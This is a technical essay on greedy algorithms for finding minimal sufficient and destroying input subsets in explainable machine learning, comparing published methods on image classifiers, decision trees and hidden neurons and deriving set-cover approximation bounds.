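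Repetition doesn't help if the scores lead the search to a larger set. Suppose the ten b's together give a score of 1, a alone gives 0.95, and δ is 0.9. Removing a from the full input now leaves the score unchanged, while removing any b lowers it to 0.95. Best-step elimination therefore removes a first every time and returns the ten b's. It misses the smaller set, a alone, because it chooses each step to keep the score as high as possible.

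Forward addition finds {a} at its first step in both versions of the model. But at δ = 0.9 it fails on the three-component example used earlier for rankings, where one component scores 0.6 alone and the other two score 0.3 each but together score 1.0. Forward addition starts with the strongest single component and ends up with all three, while backward elimination removes that component and returns the other two. At δ = 0.5, forward addition finds the smaller set, returning the single component while backward elimination still returns the pair.

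Destroying sets have the same problem. In the model a AND (b₁ OR … OR b₁₀), removing a alone destroys the prediction. Suppose we start with everything removed and put components back as long as the prediction stays destroyed. If we put a back first, all ten b's have to stay out.

### Greedy runs on the grouped classifier

The grouped classifier outputs 1 if any of its five groups of three components is complete. With zeros as replacements, forward addition gets no information from its first two steps, because one or two components cannot complete a group. It chooses at random until some group has two members, then selects the third because adding it raises v to 1. The resulting set has between 3 and 7 components, and 4.8 on average.

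Replacing removed components with fair coin flips solves this problem. Before the first step, v is already 0.487, because a group can be complete by chance. The first component raises v to 0.560. At the second step, adding another member of the same group raises v to 0.707, while adding a member of a different group raises it only to 0.623. The search therefore stays in the same group and reaches v = 1 with the third component. It finds a smallest set after 42 evaluations, regardless of how it breaks ties.

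Coin flips don't help in the same way when the aim is to destroy the prediction. Greedy removal starts from the full input and removes the component that lowers v most. Under either removal rule, v stays at 1 as long as one group is complete, so no removal lowers v until the search has broken four groups and only the last is complete. Until then, it may remove second and third members of groups it has already broken. The table gives the sizes for all the searches with zeros, random tie-breaking and δ = 1.

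| Search | Aim | Size found | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward addition from nothing | preserve | 3 to 7, average 4.8 | 3 |
| Backward elimination | preserve | 3 | 3 |
| Greedy removal from the full input | destroy | 5 to 11, average 6.3 | 5 |
| Putting components back, starting with all removed | destroy | 5 | 5 |

The second and fourth searches succeed without any useful signal because they shrink a set that already qualifies until it is irreducible, and on this classifier all irreducible sets of the same kind have the same size. For the same reason, a single pass over the result of the first or third search would remove the spare components. Shrinking alone isn't enough in the example with one component against ten, because its irreducible sets have very different sizes.

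When the input is nearly empty and the missing components are set to zero, a component that works only in combination appears to contribute nothing. Random replacements reveal its contribution, because the missing partners are sometimes 1 by chance. Redundancy makes every component appear to contribute nothing when the input is nearly full. Random replacements don't help in that case, because one complete group determines the output whatever the other values are.

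Coin flips can also make the single pass worse. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the pass tries the first member of every group, then the second members, then the third. It can remove all five first members, because v is still 31/32. It ends with two members from each of three groups, for which v is 0.904. That set is irreducible but has six components, twice the minimum. Best-step elimination returns three, because it lowers v only when it has to.

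With coin flips and δ = 0.9, the smallest destroying set has eight components, and greedy removal finds a set of that size in about 82% of runs. Its uninformed early choices do little harm because three of the groups have to lose a second member anyway.

### Sufficient input subsets

A single search finds only one set, so it can't show whether other parts of the input would also preserve the prediction. Carter and colleagues therefore repeat the search, permanently removing each sufficient input subset they find, until the remaining components no longer preserve the prediction. This produces disjoint sets that each preserve the prediction. Finding K of them takes on the order of Kn² evaluations, though a graphics processor can run the evaluations within each step in parallel.

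On the grouped classifier, the collection is exactly the five groups, and finding it takes 270 evaluations. Carter and colleagues apply the method to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. They show a review with three disjoint sets of words, each enough for a positive aroma prediction. If v is monotone, at least three words must be removed before this prediction changes.

They also work out what the algorithm returns for several simple kinds of model:

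- If the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, the first set consists of the components with the largest contributions, and no other set of the same size gives a higher score.
- If the score is the maximum of several functions of separate groups, and each group is just enough to reach the threshold by itself, the algorithm returns every group, starting with the highest-scoring one.
- If the score is the minimum of such functions, it returns one set containing all the groups.

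The second result applies to the model where a scores 0.95 and the ten b's score 1. The first set in the collection is the ten b's and the second is {a}, so anyone who reads the whole collection will find the smallest set.

This works only because the two sets are disjoint. Suppose we add a component c that every preserving set must contain, so that the model is c AND (a OR (b₁ AND … AND b₁₀)). If the search removes a first, it returns c and the ten b's. Nothing preserves the prediction once c is gone, so the collection ends after this one set of 11 components and never includes the smallest set, {a, c}. The number of sets in the collection is only a lower limit on how many disjoint preserving sets the input has.

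Carter and colleagues argue against the destructive alternative, which chooses a set because its removal changes the prediction. They say such a set can contain adversarial artefacts and that its effect depends on the rest of the input. A sufficient subset, by contrast, has to support the prediction by itself, but this doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise the evidence.

### Five per cent of the pixels

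Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same procedure to three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For images that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they looked for sets of pixels that kept the confidence at 99%. The sets contained on average less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, and looked like nonsense to people.

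They then kept only the last 5% of pixels to be removed from each test image. The networks classified these reduced images as accurately as the full ones and were slightly more confident about them, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Backward elimination can produce this result when v is not monotone, because it removes pixels that count against the prediction.

A subset that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for another. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Testing each network on the other's subsets in this way would help to interpret the different masks SEAMS found for two networks.

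Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on. The search may also contribute. It chooses from an enormous number of subsets using only one network's score, so it may pick pixels that suit that network's peculiarities.

To test whether the patterns were real properties of the data, the researchers trained new networks on only the kept pixels. These networks lost little accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, and did much better than networks trained on random 5% subsets. One objection is that the positions of the kept pixels could carry information about the label, even if their colours did not, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels. Keeping the positions and scrambling the colours would help check this.

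Ties affected these results too. For ResNet20, the kept pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image, which the researchers traced to tie-breaking in the search. A reader who saw only the map of kept pixels might have concluded that the network relied mainly on the bottom edge.

Best-step elimination is too slow for the larger photographs in ImageNet, so Carter and colleagues introduced a faster version. For each batch, it computes the gradient of the score, uses it to rank the remaining pixels, and removes the batch. With 50,176 pixels and batches of 100, this takes about 500 gradient computations instead of 1.26 billion evaluations. The resulting sets are sufficient but may be larger than those from best-step elimination.

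Redundancy is one reason to expect larger sets. A gradient estimates the effect of removing each pixel alone, so every copy of a piece of evidence may look dispensable, and one batch may remove them all. On the grouped classifier, removing a batch of five with one member from every group would lower v from 1 to 0, and the smallest preserving set on the path would be the full input.

Misclassified images often had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones. Averaging several networks, or hiding random parts of the input during training, made the sets somewhat more meaningful. Training networks to resist adversarial changes did not remove the problem.

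### Greedy and exact sizes on decision trees

None of these image experiments shows how close the greedy sets came to the smallest ones, but decision trees allow that comparison. Every input follows one path through a tree, so a program can compute v under the random-value rule by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. Izza and colleagues use this to run the single pass quickly and to give an exact solver the problem of finding a smallest set.

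In their worked example, a small tree predicts the positive class for the three-component input (4, 4, 2). Keeping components 1 and 3 guarantees the prediction. Keeping only component 3 preserves it for 15 of the 16 combinations of values of the other two, so the random-value rule with δ = 0.93 needs one component instead of two.

They explained up to 500 predictions on each of seven datasets with trees, and up to 100 on each of six datasets with decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. The average sizes in some of the larger comparisons were:

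| Dataset and model | δ | Greedy | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, tree | 1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Adult, tree | 0.95 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Adult, tree | 0.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Spambase, tree | 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Lending, diagram | 0.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe, diagram | 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Over all the datasets and thresholds, the greedy average never exceeded the exact one by more than 0.2 components. On the trees the greedy search took at most 0.01 seconds per prediction on average, while the exact solver took up to 18 seconds. At least 94.6% of the greedy sets were irreducible in every case, despite the lack of monotonicity. (The text describes some of these as smallest sets, but the experiment tested only irreducibility.)

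On Spambase at δ = 0.9, the greedy and exact sets both averaged 2.4 components, but the largest greedy set had eight and the largest exact set had six, so the greedy search kept two components too many in at least one case. On the lending data at δ = 1, the greedy average (7.9) is below the supposed minimum (8.0), so differences of 0.1 mean little.

A more serious problem is that the exact search for trees, as the paper describes it, considers only the components on the path that the input follows, and a smaller preserving set may lie off that path. For example, the model a OR (b₁ AND … AND b₁₀) can be written as a tree that tests the b's first and tests a only if one of them is 0. When every component is 1, the path tests all ten b's and never a. The greedy search and the exact solver would both return the ten b's and miss the smaller set {a}. The comparison shows that greedy search loses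 little within a path of 5 to 12 components, which is about the average length in these trees, but it doesn't show that the sets are the smallest for the model.

Izza and colleagues also ran Anchor, which looks for similar sets by sampling, with its precision target at the default of 0.95. On the Adult data with uniform random samples, Anchor's sets averaged 10.0 components and preserved the prediction with probability 0.937. The sets from the greedy search at δ = 0.95 averaged 6.3 components and a probability of 0.986. The greedy search probably did better partly because it calculated v exactly, which is feasible only for models where counting is easy.

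For naive Bayes classifiers, which combine evidence from each component as if the components were independent, the researchers reported only the sizes of sets found by greedy search. On a mushroom dataset, sets that guaranteed the prediction averaged 10.7 components. The average fell to 5.1 when the researchers allowed a 5% chance of a different prediction and shrank only the sets with more than seven components.

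More recently, Refaeli and colleagues found similar results for sparse additive models. Greedy deletion came close to the exact minimum on the datasets where it ran quickly. Both sets of results come from tabular models with few components, so they may not hold for images.

### Greedy search among hidden neurons

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, compared greedy and exhaustive search over sets of 20 hidden neurons (the units between the input and the output) in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Instead of v, they measured how much information about the digit passes through a set of neurons to the output. This measure is an average over many images, so the result describes the network's general behaviour rather than one prediction.

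Their algorithm, best-step elimination, needs 210 evaluations, compared with 1,048,575 for an exhaustive search of all non-empty sets. It took about 30 seconds, while the exhaustive search took about 24 hours. They tested it on an ordinary network and on a control made from ten small networks, each trained to recognise one digit with two hidden neurons. In the control, it correctly identified the pair of hidden neurons that carried information about each digit.

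Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets carried more information than the greedy ones. This doesn't establish Hintze and Adami's conclusion that greedy search finds the right set in almost all cases, because with over a million subsets, as many as 9,000 could still carry more information than the greedy set. It would be better to measure how much less information the greedy set carries than the best set of the same size.

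They also offer a proof that greedy removal fails only when neurons carry redundant information. Suppose there are three neurons, and removing neuron 3 loses less information than removing either of the others. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together loses at least as much as removing neuron 1 alone, so it also loses more than removing neuron 3. This is correct, but it follows from monotonicity and compares removing two neurons with removing one. Proving that the greedy sets are the best of their size would require comparing sets of equal size.

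That stronger claim is false even without redundancy between neurons. Suppose the answer has two independent parts. Neuron 1 carries 0.6 bits of information about the first part. Neurons 2 and 3 together carry 1 bit about the second part, but neither carries any information alone, because the second part depends on whether their values differ. Removing neuron 1 from the full set loses 0.6 bits, and removing either of the others loses 1 bit. Greedy search therefore removes neuron 1 and keeps the best pair. Its next removal loses the remaining bit, because neurons 2 and 3 are informative only together, whereas neuron 1 alone would have kept 0.6 bits.

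Redundancy is also a problem. Hintze and Adami describe an example with ten neurons, where a set of two and a separate set of three carry the same information. The algorithm has no basis for choosing which of these five to remove first, so it may end with the set of three. They also found that many neurons in the ordinary network carried information without being individually essential, which suggests that it had this kind of redundancy. The good result on that network is therefore encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain it.

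They suggest following every option whenever several removals tie, which would take much longer. They did not try this because they don't expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks, though they expect more failures where redundancy is significant. Repeating the search with random tie-breaking would take less computation than following every option. In their example of two sets, a single run ends with the larger one 40% of the time, and the chance that three runs all do so is 6.4%.

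## Greedy search for features that matter on average

Greedy search for the set behind one prediction has no general guarantee, partly because keeping another component can lower v. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that keeping another component can't lower the average of v over all inputs. If the components are also independent, there is a limit on how much larger a greedy set can be than the smallest one. Averaging also changes the question from why a credit model declined one applicant to which columns it relies on across all applicants.

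### Averaging over inputs

Draw an input x at random, then draw a second input z that agrees with x on some components and takes random values on the rest, conditional on the shared ones. The two averages are:

- p(S), the probability that x and z get the same label when they agree on S.
- d(S), the probability that they get different labels when they agree on everything outside S.

The preserving average p(S) is the average of v(S) under the random-value rule. The destroying average is d(S) = 1 − p(N \ S).

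For x₁ OR x₂ with fair bits, we can average v over all four inputs by hand:

| Input | Output | v, keeping nothing | v, keeping component 1 | v, keeping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |

For the input (0, 1), keeping component 1 lowers v from 3/4 to 1/2, but the other three inputs more than make up for it. The destroying averages are 1 − 1 = 0 for removing nothing, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for removing one component, and 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 for removing both. (For single inputs, the paper's appendix prints 1 minus the destroying values. The corrected values still show that v is not monotone there.)

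The preserving average gains 0.125 from the first component and 0.25 from the second, while the destroying average gains 0.25 and then 0.125. Bassan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the components are independent. The preserving average p is supermodular, so the gain from adding a given component never shrinks as the set grows. The destroying average d is submodular, so that gain never increases.

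Averaging also loses information. An AND of two fair bits has the same averages as the OR, although the attribution results for the two models were opposite at the input (1, 1). Fixing one component can guarantee that the OR outputs 1, but guaranteeing an output of 0 requires fixing both. The reverse is true for the AND. The averages combine inputs that give 1 with inputs that give 0, so they can't show whether a particular prediction is supported by duplicated evidence.

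We also have to choose the threshold more carefully when we average over predictions. With two classes, p(∅) is at least 1/2, so d cannot exceed 1/2 even if we remove every component. A destroying threshold of 0.9, which is reasonable for a single prediction, therefore cannot be reached on average.

### Why the averages have this structure

Write q_c(x_S) for the probability of class c given the values of the components in S. Once those values are fixed, x and z are two independent draws, so both get class c with probability q_c(x_S)². Therefore

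p(S) = the average over x of Σ q_c(x_S)², summing over the classes c.

(Decision-tree learners use 1 minus this sum, the Gini impurity, to measure how mixed the labels in a group are.)

Keeping another component i can't lower p, so p is monotone. Before we keep i, q_c is the average of the values it can take once we know xᵢ, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The argument holds for any distribution of inputs. Since d(S) = 1 − p(N \ S), removing more components can't lower d.

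Supermodularity requires independence. Bassan and colleagues prove supermodularity by adding one component at a time and showing that the change in the gain is a weighted sum of squares. A standard decomposition from statistics gives a shorter proof and shows more of the structure. It splits q_c into one piece for each subset T of the components. The piece for the empty set is the overall probability q_c. The piece for {1} is q_c(x₁) − q_c, and the piece for {1, 2} is q_c(x₁, x₂) − q_c(x₁) − q_c(x₂) + q_c. The pieces for larger subsets follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

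1. Adding up the pieces for all subsets of S gives back q_c(x_S), because everything else cancels.
2. If the components are independent, averaging a piece over any one of its own components gives 0. In the piece for {1}, for example, the average of q_c(x₁) is q_c.
3. Two different pieces therefore have an average product of 0, because one of them contains a component that the other lacks.
4. When we square the sum in step 1 and take the average, only the squares of the pieces remain.

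Let w(T) be the average square of the piece for T, added up over the classes. It can't be negative, and

- p(S) is the total of w(T) over all T inside S.
- d(S) is the total of w(T) over all T that share a component with S.

The second line follows from the first because the weights sum to p(N) = 1. For the OR, w is 0.625 for the empty set and 0.125 for each of {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. These weights give every value above, such as d({1}) = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

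Adding component i to S raises p by the total weight of the subsets that contain i and whose other components are all in S. Enlarging S can only add to these subsets, so the gain can't shrink. Adding i also raises d, by the total weight of the subsets that contain i but nothing already in S. This gain can't grow as S gets larger, because enlarging S can only rule out some of those subsets.

This is a weighted version of the hitting-set duality. For one prediction with a monotone v, a destroying set had to hit every preserving set, but here it has to hit subsets with enough total weight.

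### Eliminating components

Both averages are monotone, so backward elimination ends with an irreducible set for any threshold and any distribution. Bassan and colleagues use best-step elimination and forward addition, where v is now either average. The printed versions of both algorithms contain slips.

The printed elimination loop continues only while *every* removal keeps v at δ or above, but it should continue while at least one does. If the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and δ is 1, the loop stops immediately and keeps both components, because removing x₁ would lower v below δ. The appendix describes the right stopping rule. The printed addition loop chooses components from S, which starts empty. Even if it chose from outside S, it would stop as soon as one more component could reach the threshold, without adding that component.

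Each step also has to be fast. For a decision tree with independent components, Bassan and colleagues compute p(S) by summing over pairs of leaves with the same label. For each pair, they multiply three probabilities: that the values x and z share on S fit both leaves, that the remaining values of x lead to the first leaf, and that the remaining values of z lead to the second. The tree for the OR tests x₁ and then, if x₁ is 0, x₂. With S = {1}, pairing each of its three leaves with itself gives 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.75. The only other pair with the same label contributes nothing, because the two leaves require different values of x₁.

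For any other model, they take the distribution from a dataset, so x and z are always rows of the data. The model has to label each row only once, and every later evaluation of p or d just compares rows. They can therefore find irreducible sets in polynomial time, even for a neural network. For a single prediction, the same task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even on a dataset.

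An irreducible set need not be a smallest one, and there can be many irreducible sets. In a majority vote of 15 fair bits, for example, there is a threshold at which all 6,435 sets of eight components are irreducible preserving sets. But at δ = 1, only one irreducible set preserves every prediction.

### Set cover and the logarithmic bound

A guarantee on size comes from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Greedy search repeatedly chooses the set that contains the most elements not yet covered.

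Suppose there are 14 elements in two rows of seven. Five sets are available: each of the two rows (7 elements each), the first four columns together (8 elements), the next two columns together (4 elements) and the last column (2 elements). Greedy search takes the set of 8 first, since a row has only 7. It then takes the set of 4, since each row has only 3 elements left, and finally the set of 2. It uses three sets, although the two rows alone cover every element. In a larger version with two rows of 1,023, it uses ten sets instead of two.

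Greedy search can't do much worse than this. If k sets are enough to cover everything, then at every step some set covers at least a fraction 1/k of what remains. UC Riverside's *Set Cover (unweighted version)* uses this to show that at most m(1 − 1/k)ᵗ ≤ m·e^(−t/k) of m elements are uncovered after t steps. The number uncovered falls below 1 once t reaches k ln m, so greedy search needs at most k ln m sets, rounded up. The limit is 6 sets for the 14 elements and 16 for the larger version.

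*An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem* (Wolsey, 1982) extended the analysis from counting covered elements to any monotone submodular function. The destroying average d is monotone and submodular when the components are independent. Let k be the size of the smallest set with d ≥ δ, and let r be how far the current set's d falls short of δ.

1. Adding all k components of the smallest set would close the gap, because d is monotone.
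2. Because d is submodular, the gains from adding those components separately sum to at least r, so one of them gains at least r/k.
3. Greedy search does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap.
4. If the search takes t steps and the gap before the last one is r_last, then r_last ≤ δ·e^(−(t−1)/k). Rearranging gives t ≤ 1 + k ln(δ/r_last).

For functions with whole-number values, Wolsey's bound is simpler. The greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times as large as the smallest, where m is the most that any single component can add to the function's value. For other functions, the bound depends on quantities such as r_last, which can be tiny. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* says these bounds are not "fully satisfying".

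Bassan and colleagues quote a bound of the order of ln(d(N)/min d({i})), where the denominator is the smallest value of any single component. This bound doesn't hold for submodular functions in general. If we add one very heavy element to every set in the larger example, each set alone has nearly the full value, so the logarithm is close to 0, but greedy search still takes ten sets instead of two. The denominator has to reflect the small gains late in the search.

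### The grouped classifier on average

The classifier with five groups of three components shows what averaging changes. Suppose all 15 components are fair bits. Removing any one component gives d = 0.073, and a second removal adds more if it comes from a different group. Greedy search therefore takes one component from each group, with these results:

| Components removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
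| d | 0.073 | 0.141 | 0.204 | 0.263 | 0.318 |

When every component was 1, greedy removal had no useful signal until only one group was complete. Averaging over inputs provides a useful signal from the first step, because many of the inputs have a single complete group, and every member of that group matters.

With a threshold of 0.3, greedy search finds a set of five components. The logarithmic bound allows up to 11, since the gap before the last step is 0.037 and 1 + 5 ln(0.3/0.037) is about 11.5. Submodularity gives a much better check here. It implies that the value of a set is at most the sum of its members' values, so four components can reach at most 4 × 0.0733 = 0.293. This is below the threshold, so no set smaller than five can reach it. Such a check is rarely available for a single prediction of a neural network.

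Preserving the output on average is much harder than preserving it for one input. Keeping one complete group guarantees the output when every component is 1, but the preserving average for that group is only 0.575, compared with 0.500 for keeping nothing. The average is low because that group is incomplete in many inputs, and the output is 0 only when all five groups are incomplete. Reaching an average of 0.9 takes 14 of the 15 components.

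### The weaker bound for preserving sets

Step 2 of the derivation fails for the preserving average. Because p is supermodular, adding several components together can increase it by far more than the sum of their separate gains, so there may be no single component that closes a proportionate share of the gap.

Bassan and colleagues rely on a 2021 result by Shi, Yang and Wang for functions that are not submodular. It requires some limit on how much the gains can grow. Shi, Yang and Wang use a diminishing-returns ratio ξ, the largest number between 0 and 1 such that a component's gain for a small set is always at least ξ times its gain for a larger one. If ξ is positive, some component closes at least a fraction ξ/k of the gap, and the same derivation gives

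t ≤ 1 + (k/ξ) ln((δ − p(∅))/r_last).

For a supermodular function, a component gains least when we add it to the empty set and most when we add it last. So ξ is the smallest value, over all components, of

(p({i}) − p(∅)) / (p(N) − p(N \ {i})).

In terms of the weights, this is w({i})/d({i}), the share of a component's total weight that doesn't depend on interactions.

The paper prints this fraction upside down. It defines the curvature as 1 minus the smallest ratio of the last gain to the first, which suits submodular functions because their last gain is the smaller one. For the OR, the first gain is 0.125 and the last is 0.25, so the printed curvature is 1 − 2 = −1 and the printed penalty 1/(1 − curvature) is 1/2. A stronger interaction would make this penalty even smaller, when it should make the guarantee worse. The correct penalty for the OR is 1/ξ = 2. The printed bound also adds the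 penalty to the logarithm, whereas this derivation multiplies the two.

For the grouped classifier, 1/ξ is about 6.8. With a threshold of 0.57, greedy addition finds a complete group, which is a smallest set. The bound allows up to 13 of the 15 components, so it guarantees little here.

The bound disappears if ξ is 0. Suppose a model has 12 components, b₁ to b₁₀, x₁ and x₂, all fair bits. It outputs 1 if all ten b's are 1, and otherwise outputs 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. Keeping x₁ and x₂ gives p = 0.999. But adding x₁ alone gains nothing, because without x₂ it provides no information about the output, while adding any b gains a little. With δ = 0.95, greedy addition therefore takes all ten b's before either x and ends with 12 components instead of two. The factor grows without limit as the number of b's increases.

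This example also contradicts a step in the proof that the bound is finite. Bassan and colleagues first discard every component the model ignores, because they take these to be exactly the components with no gain on their own. Here x₁ has no gain on its own, yet it changes the output in all but 1 of 1,024 combinations of the b's. Elimination removes the b's, which barely matter once x₁ and x₂ are present, and returns the smallest set.

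### Independence and real datasets

The guarantees on size assume independent components, and Bassan and colleagues give a counterexample with dependent ones. Their model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two components are usually equal. They are both 0 with probability 0.4 and both 1 with probability 0.3, while (0, 1) has probability 0.2 and (1, 0) has 0.1. Keeping x₂ raises p from 0.52 to 0.60 if we keep nothing else, but adds nothing once we keep x₁. The gain from x₂ shrinks when we keep more components, so p is not supermodular.

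This is the redundancy in the data described earlier, and an exact copy is the extreme case. If x₂ always equals x₁ and each value is equally likely, removing either component leaves d at 0, but removing both raises it to 0.5. Greedy removal again has no signal at its first step. Assuming independence therefore excludes duplicated columns, which are one of the main reasons preserving and destroying sets differ.

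The assumption also fits badly with a finite dataset. If m components vary independently, every combination of their values must occur, so the dataset needs at least 2ᵐ rows, or 1,048,576 for 20 components. The printed form of the destroying bound is of the order of ln(|D|²), where |D| is the number of rows. With 1,048,576 rows that logarithm is 27.7, but a set chosen from 20 components can be at most 20 times as large as the smallest non-empty one. We could also try every subset of the components, since there are no more subsets than rows. Exhaustive search therefore takes polynomial time under the theorem's conditions, and greedy search is unnecessary.

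The structure is more useful when the independent distribution doesn't come from a list of rows, for example with a decision tree and a known probability for each value. For a neural network, one could draw each component separately from its own column and estimate p by sampling, which takes two model runs per pair. Some of the sampled inputs would not resemble any real input. Bassan and colleagues leave open how much sampling error the guarantees can tolerate.

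They also claim that the logarithmic factor is the best possible for destroying sets on a dataset without independence, by translating set cover into a dataset. The translation appears to have a gap, because two rows with different labels count towards d(S) only if S contains *every* component on which they differ, whereas an element in set cover counts as soon as one chosen set contains it.

For a dataset, finding the smallest preserving set at δ = 1 is a set cover problem. Every pair of rows with different labels must differ on at least one kept component, as in the hazard sensor example. The number of these pairs that a set separates is a monotone submodular function with whole-number values, so Wolsey's simpler bound applies without assuming independence. With 1,000 rows and two classes, there are at most 250,000 such pairs, and a greedy search that counts separated pairs finds a set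 at most about 13 times as large as the smallest one.

If a column has a different value in every row, such as an account number or a precise measurement, comparing rows gives p = 1 when that column alone is kept, because no two rows match on it. The search would then return the column even if the model ignored it. Grouping measurements into intervals reduces this problem, and it makes sense to drop identifiers before the search.

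### What averages leave out about one prediction

Averaging doesn't make single predictions easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bounded approximation when explaining one input of a neural network or tree ensemble, even if the dataset has only one row. If that row is all zeros, removing a component means setting it to 0.

The claim holds for destroying sets. If the model is a formula that is false when all its variables are 1, a set destroys this output when setting its members to 0 makes the formula true. Finding a destroying set of any size would therefore solve SAT. The claim is too strong for preserving sets, because the full input always preserves the prediction and is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty preserving set. However, the padding that Wäldchen and colleagues used in their hardness proof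 also works with a baseline of zeros, and it rules out an approximation factor of n^(1−α) for any fixed α between 0 and 1. Some restricted models are exceptions, such as the sparse additive ones for which Refaeli and colleagues compute the smallest sets of both kinds for a single input.

A set with a high average can also fail badly on a particular input. If p(S) is 0.95, at most 10% of inputs can have v(S) at or below 1/2, because more would pull the average below 0.95. But those inputs may be the ones that matter most. Suppose a fraud detector flags 1% of transactions. Keeping nothing gives p = 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98, so at δ = 0.95 the smallest preserving set is empty, even though keeping nothing preserves the prediction for a flagged transaction with probability only 0.01.
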